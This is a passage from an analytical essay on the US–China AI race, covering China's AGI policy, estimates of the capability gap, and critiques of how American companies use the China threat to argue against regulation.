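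Sceptics mainly cite the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, and the text supports them. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target of over 70% "penetration" for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. It covers crop breeding, elder care, workplace safety and public tenders, but never mentions AGI or superintelligence. A later policy on manufacturing, translated by the Washington research centre CSET, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose models.

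But the plan's failure to mention AGI proves less than the sceptics suggest, because a government wouldn't normally announce a research goal in a plan for spreading AI through the economy. The State Council also asked for faster breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology". Developers need very large clusters to train the most capable models, not for uses such as elder care.

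The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, mentions something like AGI in half a sentence. In Euclera's *15th Five Year Plan*, an English translation, the planners promise to encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026), quotes the Chinese sentence, which has no word for "actively". The Chinese term for "general AI" can also mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a mind that matches a person's. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first important national policy document to mention AGI, but a commenter replying to the forum post objects that the term has been in Chinese plans since 2017. They seem to disagree mainly about translation.

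Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI. She infers that officials consider it worth exploring over several years but not urgent. She also calls the half-sentence the closest the plan comes to AGI, but she overlooks a box on brain science where the planners say they want to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". Most of that box is about brain research and disease, so the line does little to weaken her conclusion.

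The planners were cautious about AGI, but they took competition seriously. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, and noted military metaphors about storming fortified positions and winning "the strategic initiative". MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that China had pledged "extraordinary measures" to become a leader in AI and other fields. In the chapter on core technologies, however, the planners apply what looks like the same phrase to chips, machine tools, instruments, basic software, materials and biomanufacturing. The list starts with the chips that AI runs on but doesn't include AI itself.

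Transformer adds that a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require centralising compute, which Beijing has made no concerted move to do. However, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes a national network that is meant to pool compute by sending work to underused data centres. That would reduce waste, but it wouldn't give one project a huge number of chips. Training a frontier model requires chips that exchange data constantly, so scattered data centres with spare capacity are a poor substitute for one big cluster. For very large clusters, the planners ordered only "feasibility studies". A government that expected AGI within two years would be unlikely to start with studies, though the sceptics would have to reconsider if construction followed.

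### What Chinese companies want, and what they can afford

Comparing China's government with America's AI companies makes the two countries look more different than they are. Some American officials don't believe in a race to AGI either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction", according to Transformer. The American companies are the ones pursuing AGI, so it is fairer to compare them with Chinese companies.

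Several leaders of Chinese AI companies say they want AGI too. Costigan notes that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said so publicly, and Transformer reports the same of the chief executives of Zhipu and Alibaba. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) treats Liang and Alibaba's Eddie Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI. But only a handful of American companies are in the race, so a few Chinese companies of this size would be enough to make up the other side.

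Graham Webster of Stanford says Americans tell a heroic story in which one lab reaches AGI and humanity enters a new era, and he doesn't find that "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. Some prominent Chinese scientists also expect to reach AGI by a different route. Zhu Songchun, who leads an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that real AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. If they are right, American companies may be spending their money on the wrong thing. But these disagreements are about how to build AGI and what it would mean, and a lab can build a very capable model without believing that AGI will begin a new era.

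The difference in money is much clearer. The four largest American cloud companies announced about $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised in total with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI, but that comparison is already out of date. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government testing centre, reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025 but was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and $65 billion by mid-July. At that price, the company could raise over $3 billion by selling new shares worth 5% of its value, which is more than it had raised in its whole history but still small next to $650 billion.

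Low spending is also ambiguous evidence about aims. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scaling because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Spreading AI through industry suits a country with many factories, many mid-level engineers and plenty of data about particular sectors. This is a sensible explanation of what Chinese labs can do with the chips they have, but it leaves open what they would do with ten times as many.

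Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 are better evidence for the sceptics. A government that thought the next two years would decide the race would take the chips and worry about Huawei later. Restricting them doesn't look much like a sprint to AGI, although it would suit a government preparing for decades of competition.

The state is paying for that longer competition. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed that agencies apply a 20% discount to domestic products when comparing bids. Subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Paul Triolo adds that some large banks are aiming for about 30% growth in lending to innovative companies. These measures would strengthen Chinese AI regardless of how anyone intends to use it.

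Janes, which covers defence, reports that the Five-Year Plan gives priority to what the Chinese military calls "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. Those priorities suggest that the military would use powerful AI if Chinese companies built it, which is Amodei's worry. They don't show that it wants AGI, since an army can want better drones without wanting AGI.

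### How many months behind

An evaluator can measure the gap in months by giving models from both countries the same tests and finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and compared the best publicly released American and Chinese models over time on a set of benchmarks. It found a lag of about eight months, so DeepSeek had reached roughly the American level of the previous August (CAISI, 2026).

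In November 2025, CAISI had reached a similar conclusion, without the figure, about Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones (CAISI, 2025). CAISI has some reason to find American models ahead. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and its duties under the Action Plan include evaluating Chinese models. However, an alarming result about Chinese models might help its budget just as much.

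Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, made the gap between American and Chinese models look much smaller. In rankings by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, put the gap at a couple of weeks.

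K3 would have been the top model until the newest American models came out, so the lag is only the time since their release. But this counts only models that the public can use, and the lag would probably be longer if the comparison included restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

K3 also did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found it "significantly below" the most recent frontier models, though it beat Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged a month earlier to be probably the most capable open-weight model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. American developers try to block dangerous answers, so a company training on their models' answers might collect fewer dangerous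 ones, but this is a guess.

Two other estimates are easy to misread. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated a gap of about four months between open-weight and closed models, not between Chinese and American ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the figure is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. But it would not reflect a better Chinese model that was closed, and it would shrink if an American company released a strong open-weight model, even if China had made no progress. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated a gap of four to seven months, but only on cyber tasks.

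Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, gives one of the lowest figures for the gap. He writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that it has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, but doesn't explain how he measured it.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, tested in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best public American models, on several benchmarks | About 8 months |
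| Graylin, spring 2026 | Chinese and American frontier models, by an unstated method | 2–3 months |
| Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, on K3, summer 2026 | Kimi K3 with the newest American models | A couple of weeks |
| UK AISI and CAISI, on K3, July 2026 | Kimi K3 with the newest frontier models, on cyber tasks | "Significantly below", with no figure in months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight with closed models | About 4 months |
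| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks only | 4–7 months |

"A few months" is a fair summary of the American lead in models that the public can use, but more exact estimates are unreliable. The policies are sensitive to the exact number. If American developers slowed to half speed, a two-week lead would last one month and an eight-month lead would last 16 months.

### More than one contest

Other analysts think a single gap, however carefully measured, leaves out most of the competition. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argued this in a January 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, reposted as QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He lists several contests, over the best models, computing infrastructure, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others.

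Kahl thinks the most likely outcome is "asymmetric" bipolarity, with American companies ahead in advanced services and Chinese companies ahead in cheaper technology and physical machines. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. But he thinks the two countries' best models already differ only marginally at drafting text or writing routine code.

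Kyle Chan of Brookings sees Chinese developers racing towards efficiency, adoption and physical integration. To improve efficiency, for example, Alibaba stores the numbers inside its models less precisely, which can halve the memory they need without making them noticeably worse. Chinese developers encourage adoption by giving models away. By early 2026, developers had downloaded more Chinese than American models from Hugging Face, and Airbnb's chief executive said that its customer service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's models. In physical integration, several Chinese companies were already selling phones with assistants that can operate apps, and others were preparing to make thousands of humanoid robots.

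Chan doesn't claim that China has given up on powerful models. Brookings describes Chinese companies as "also rushing to build world-class foundation models", which are general-purpose models that developers build other products on. The difference is one of emphasis. China's government subsidises chips and robots, but it hasn't chosen them over better models.

Graylin distinguishes four kinds of race: a simple race to a benchmark, an arms race, an innovation race with many winners, and a platform race that never ends. He thinks the United States focuses on the first two while China does well in the others, which he considers more valuable in the long run. For example, China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots.

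Graylin's best argument is that armed forces can't use a model on the day it comes out. American certification for classified work can take more than 12 months, and Graylin cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a Claude model that was 20 months old. Suppose the United States leads by eight months but takes 12 to approve a model, while China takes three. American forces would then be using models 12 months behind the American frontier and Chinese forces models 11 months behind it, so the longer approval time would cancel the American lead. The three months are an assumption, but Graylin says that Chinese agencies have far fewer such delays.

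Graylin is less convincing when he turns to game theory. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for hares separately, and one who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Graylin compares the United States to a hunter chasing the stag of superintelligence alone while China collects hares. But the lone hunter fails because catching a stag takes two people, and Graylin gives no reason why building superintelligence would take two countries. Making it safe might well take two, which is a better reason to cooperate, but then the danger is that one country succeeds in building it alone.

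All three positions depend on the contests staying separate. If general models become good enough to do most of the research on robots, drones and chips, the country with the best models could catch up in those fields too. Amodei expects this soon. The present pattern doesn't prove him wrong, because today's models may not be good enough yet. One test would be whether American robotics companies start gaining on Chinese ones as American models improve. If they don't, Kahl's view becomes more plausible.

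### Which claims depend on which answers

China could take the lead without aiming at AGI. Its companies might build a stronger model than they expected while trying to sell more cloud services, and its government would then have to decide what to do with the model. Plans written in 2025 would not help much in predicting that decision.

Whether such a lead would be dangerous depends more on technology and war than on China. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think superintelligence could let one state disarm its rivals, whereas the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even if a rival had superintelligence. Others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. Graylin offers reassurance by pointing out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, but Amodei thinks a few years may be enough for a lead to be decisive.

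The table shows what some of the companies' claims need to be true.

| Claim | Must China be seeking AGI? | Must it be close? | Must a Chinese lead matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman to intelligence officials, 2017 (alleged): China has an AGI Manhattan Project | Yes, as a state project | No | Yes |
| Lehane: the CCP is determined to overtake the United States by 2030 | No, only leadership in AI | Yes | Yes |
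| Amodei: keep advanced chips from China | No | Only if it gets the chips | Yes |
| Anthropic: close Chinese competitors make labs skip safety measures | No | Yes | Only in the eyes of companies and officials |
| Zuckerberg: a month's delay could put American leadership at risk | No | Yes, within a month or two | Yes |
| Huang: without Nvidia's chips, China will export a rival platform | No | No, "good enough" will do | Yes, for trade and standards |
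| Amodei: the United States can slow down only by the amount of its lead | No, only to keep improving its models | Yes | Yes |

Only the claim Altman allegedly made depends on China having a state programme to build AGI, and officials reportedly found no sign of one. Lehane's claim has some basis in the 2030 goal of China's 2017 plan, although a country could achieve that goal without AGI. Showing that Beijing isn't seeking AGI would therefore refute the most dramatic version of the story, but not most of the policy arguments. The companies have offered much more evidence that China is close than that a Chinese lead would be decisive.

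China's aims still affect how fast the gap would close. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If that is right, Beijing is less likely to order a rapid push as soon as American companies slow down, and the lead would last longer than Amodei fears. But a government can change its aims much faster than it can build a chip industry, and some sceptics warn that American talk of a race could prompt China to change its aims.

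Even if China is not racing for the same goal, its models would keep improving because Chinese labs, like American ones, face commercial competition. Graylin describes them as competing with each other for survival far more than they coordinate against the United States. ByteDance is fighting for consumers at home, MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Moonshot competes with both. A Chinese lab that slowed down could lose its customers to another Chinese lab. He accepts that the state can still direct these companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

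## The charge that the China story serves the companies, and the replies

Some critics doubt that China is racing to AGI and say that American companies are racing one another. They also say that the companies promoted the China story because it benefits them, that the story makes sensible rules look like surrender, and that it could provoke the race it describes. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal, and a reader could accept one and reject the rest.

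### A race with most of its runners in America

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, argued in a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He wrote that the story of a US–China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him at length. In The Wire China, he wrote that American companies were racing each other to AGI, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

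He relies mainly on public statements and policies, which can show what each government says it wants but not what Chinese labs would do if they had more chips.

His claim is also narrower than the paper's title, because it concerns only a race to lasting dominance through superintelligence. He has never denied that the two countries compete. His slides for a 2019 talk, *AGI* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019), list "many different competitions", including those over research talent and emerging markets, and quote the Chinese government's aim of building a "first-mover advantage" in AI. In the 2025 paper he accepted that AI might at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely, so the story could become true in a few years even if it is false today.

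Rendall and colleagues quote a bolder claim by Ó hÉigeartaigh, that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a race to superintelligence. Chinese leaders do use competitive language about AI in general. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Xi Jinping ordering China in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and the computer scientist Gao Wen calling AI the "strategic commanding height" of competition among major powers. Neither man was talking about superintelligence, so these remarks don't contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, but Americans didn't invent the wider idea of a contest over AI.

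The two competitions are also less separate than his account suggests. American companies release better models sooner because they are racing one another, and Chinese labs learn from those models. Cheap Chinese models then take over the simpler work, which gives American companies another reason to stay at the frontier, where customers still pay high prices. Ó hÉigeartaigh could accept all of this, since a Chinese lab competing for customers isn't seeking global dominance. But it means a slowdown in either country would probably affect the other.

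### Who promoted the story, and who was paid

"When the Chips Are Down", a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the industry's use of the China story and is the basis for much of Transformer's article. Some of its clearest examples come from companies that sell to the military. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the data analysis company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

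Researchers can follow statements, contracts and careers to establish who used an argument and who did well in the same years, but showing that the argument won the contracts is much harder. Wang spoke to the subcommittee in July 2023, after Scale had its $249 million deal, so his warning can't explain that deal. The war in Ukraine and the arrival of ChatGPT in those years could each have led the Pentagon to spend more on AI. A stronger test would include companies that warned about China and won no contracts.

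The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them support from the US government and possibly from other countries that want to compete. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that the race story turns developers into strategic assets, which justifies aggressive investment and lets private companies shape the rules they must follow. Its example is Stargate, the $500 billion data centre project that President Trump endorsed. But most of Stargate's money was to come from private investors, who had commercial reasons to want data centres, so the project is better evidence that the story helps companies get permits and political favour than that it gets them public money.

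Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats. Those groups had privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies. AI companies also have privileged information, including Anthropic's records of the alleged Chinese copying.

A company that benefits from a claim about China may still be right. Suppose an official thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that the company would make it with 90% probability if it were true and 80% if it were false. Hearing the claim should raise the official's estimate only to about 53%. The company's interest is no reason to think the claim false, but its statement is almost no evidence that the claim is true, so the official needs evidence from other sources.

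### Officials and think tanks with their own reasons

Plenty of people outside the companies held similar views for reasons that did not depend on a developer's revenue. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, says the idea of using compute as a chokepoint first became popular among people working on AI alignment. He thinks the philosopher Nick Bostrom indirectly inspired some of it. Triolo, who considers the policy a costly mistake, also blames Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan, members of Congress critical of China, and Washington think tanks.

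Tarun Chhabra's career fits this account. He worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and then in the Biden White House before he became Anthropic's head of national security. He had already helped to make the case for chip controls as an official, so he didn't get that view from Anthropic, though a company can still strengthen a view by hiring people who hold it.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, shows how varied the think tanks' views are. One essay argues that faster AGI development could make the balance between states more stable, while another warns that "unbridled AI competition invites disaster". An organisation that only wanted to promote a race would be unlikely to have commissioned the second essay.

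These groups are not fully independent, though. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by one of Facebook's founders, funded both RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and helped to pay for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and it has close links with Anthropic. But its money has evidently gone to people on both sides, since the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article attacking the race story.

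The critics are also a small, connected group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent papers would be. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote four of the main texts, and other critics cite him for central points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued against a race in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) before they wrote their paper with Rendall.

### Regulation as a question of national survival

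Abiri, a law professor, focuses more on how people use the race against regulation than on whether it exists. He calls the resulting belief, that a country must give up safety oversight to win, the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that choices about regulation usually have several legitimate answers, but security language turns them into "binary questions of national survival". A senator deciding how often companies should test their models can then seem to be deciding whether America survives, which makes leniency look patriotic.

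Abiri's most extreme example is a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. He calls the security argument "nearly irresistible", but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senators had many reasons, including child safety and the rights of states, and the warning about China evidently didn't outweigh them.

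Abiri then grants, for the sake of argument, that the contest is real, and asks whether deregulation would help win it. He points out that the gap between American and Chinese systems on one measure of performance fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, skipping safety tests gives a country little lasting advantage. An opponent of regulation could use the same figure to argue that America might lose its lead after even a short delay. The answer depends on whether a brief lead could be decisive, which Amodei and his critics also disagree about.

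He also argues that good rules can speed up innovation. Much of the research he cites is on environmental regulation, and one review of that field found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is useful evidence against the view that all rules are ruinous, but it may not apply to AI, because car makers usually have years to adapt to a new standard, while AI developers measure their leads in months.

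Abiri's reading of the texts shows how the argument works and how widely politicians and companies use it, but not how many laws failed because of it. He also treats the responses of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the White House as evidence of a single security framing, although Google named no rival country. Anthropic used national security to ask for federal testing, which shows that security language can support regulation as well as defeat it.

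Describing the race as a matter of survival would be accurate if an authoritarian government could use AI to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei both think a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. Even Rendall and colleagues consider it reasonable to fear that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. They add that an American monopoly might empower a dictator in the United States, and that it would hardly matter who won if nobody could control the AI. Fear of authoritarian control is therefore a good reason to care who leads, but it doesn't justify skipping tests that might help keep the winner's AI under control.

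### Can talk of a race start one?

In a 2018 paper, "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage", Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race and those of somebody winning it. They warned that the rhetoric could discourage the careful public discussion that AI needs, even without a race, and that it could help to bring a race about. Rendall and colleagues made the same argument in 2026, writing that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

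The argument works only under certain conditions, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose each country can either race or take care, and gets these payoffs:

| | The other takes care | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If a country thinks its rival has a 20% chance of racing, its expected payoff is 3.2 from taking care and 2.8 from racing, so it takes care. If it thinks the chance is 40%, the payoffs are 2.4 and 2.6, so it races. The tipping point is a one-in-three chance. Talk that pushes either country's estimate above that point could start a race that neither wanted.

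If racing alone is worth 5, because the winner gains a decisive advantage, then racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and talk about the rival's intentions doesn't change that. Someone who already believes in a decisive advantage can therefore dismiss the worry about rhetoric. But a speech that persuades Beijing that the winner takes everything can turn the first situation into this one.

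The United States has acted on an imaginary lead before. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead, but his administration still went on with a large build-up, which left Soviet leaders with an actual missile gap to close.

The evidence is thinner for AI. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a set of essays from a Cambridge project directed by Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy. The contributors warn that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. The project's page, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), says the essays explore the metaphor's limits and origins. Essays like these can explain how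 the framing might fulfil itself, but they don't measure whether it is doing so.

Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" is probably the best example of American words changing Chinese conduct. Beijing turned against Nvidia's H20 after he made it. That pushed China towards making its own chips, which isn't the same as racing to AGI. After years of American warnings about a race, China's 2026 Five-Year Plan had only half a sentence on AGI. If the rhetoric is provoking China to race for AGI, the effect has been slow, although the warnings have become much louder since 2024.

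American policy may provoke China more than American rhetoric does. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which Washington takes more aggressive measures to hold back Chinese AI and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Chip controls would alarm Beijing even if no American called the competition a race. Critics who object to the rhetoric but support the controls, as some people worried about AI safety do, have to explain why the rhetoric would provoke China more than the controls do.

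### Which United States?

The phrase "America must win" treats a country as a single actor with one plan. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) argues that the strategies of the United States, China and the European Union depend on their internal features, such as constitutional powers and legal institutions. For example, Trump angered Washington's own national security experts when he let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, Phenomenal World reports. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were racing.

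It is also unclear who would hold an American lead. In practice it would belong to a few companies, which sell worldwide and disagree about whether China should get chips or open models. An official who wants an American lead still has to decide whether the government would control the technology and what to do if the leading company refused to cooperate.

Critics also wrongly treat the companies as united when they write that "Silicon Valley" persuaded Washington to accept the story. Anthropic and Nvidia made opposite arguments about chips, and one opposed the policy that the other promoted.

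### The companies without a Chinese competitor

The critics' case raises the question of whether American companies would slow down if no Chinese lab were close. Their behavior when Chinese labs were much further behind provides a rough test. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google declared its first "code red" within weeks, when no Chinese developer had a comparable product. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic released Claude and Google began to open its chatbot, Bard, to the public. That month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, but none of the leading developers paused.

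American companies clearly did not need a Chinese lab close behind them to hurry. They might still have hurried partly because they feared a future Chinese challenge. According to Abiri, Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that a pause would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". But the launches of spring 2023 look like companies responding to one another.

Amodei's estimates of the leads support the same conclusion. If American developers are usually closer to one another than to any Chinese lab, closing every Chinese lab would do little to help a company that slowed down alone, because its closest rivals would still be competing with it. Kimi K3 complicates this argument, because a Chinese model that strong may sometimes be the nearest competitor.

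Companies that wouldn't slow down alone might still do so together or if the law required it, and China's absence could make more difference in those cases. Without Chinese competitors, the limit Amodei puts on a joint slowdown would disappear, and so would Trump's argument about staying ahead. China may therefore matter more as a reason for the government not to restrain the companies than as the cause of their haste. This is uncertain, because both men have also given other reasons for their positions.

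The Manhattan Project, which people on all sides of this debate invoke, is a discouraging example of people continuing a project after their original reason for it had disappeared. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. The comparison is imperfect, since the United States was still at war with Japan.

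We can't tell from this evidence whether executives are sincere about China. We also can't tell how much faster they have moved since Chinese labs caught up, because models, money and customers all changed at the same time. But their conduct does suggest that most of the commercial pressure would remain without the Chinese labs.

### What the framing does to opinion

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude at Anthropic, left for Google DeepMind in 2025. He wrote publicly that he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's anti-China statements, and that this disagreement accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave. Anthropic had recently grouped China with "adversarial" nations when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies. Yao thought most of his former colleagues would also disagree with that description.

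This is one researcher's account, and he had other reasons for leaving. He also left Anthropic for another American-owned developer rather than a Chinese one. But American developers employ many Chinese researchers, who also hear the language aimed at Beijing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". These reactions, along with the complaint that Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai, suggest that the framing has drawbacks, but a few people's accounts aren't enough to establish how common such reactions are.

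Some older experimental evidence about the American public comes from a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. They told all respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article arguing either that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead or that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. On average, respondents weakly agreed both that the country should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China. Those who read Elon Musk's warning about the risks supported cooperation significantly more than military investment.

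Many people evidently saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. But the experiment can't measure the effect of the race framing itself, because everyone in it, including the comparison group, first read that a race was beginning. The questions also weren't about safety rules for American companies.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the China story reduces support for safety rules. It wouldn't be hard to run one. Researchers could describe the same safety bill to three randomly assigned groups, telling one that China is racing the United States, another that American companies are racing each other, and the third nothing about a race.
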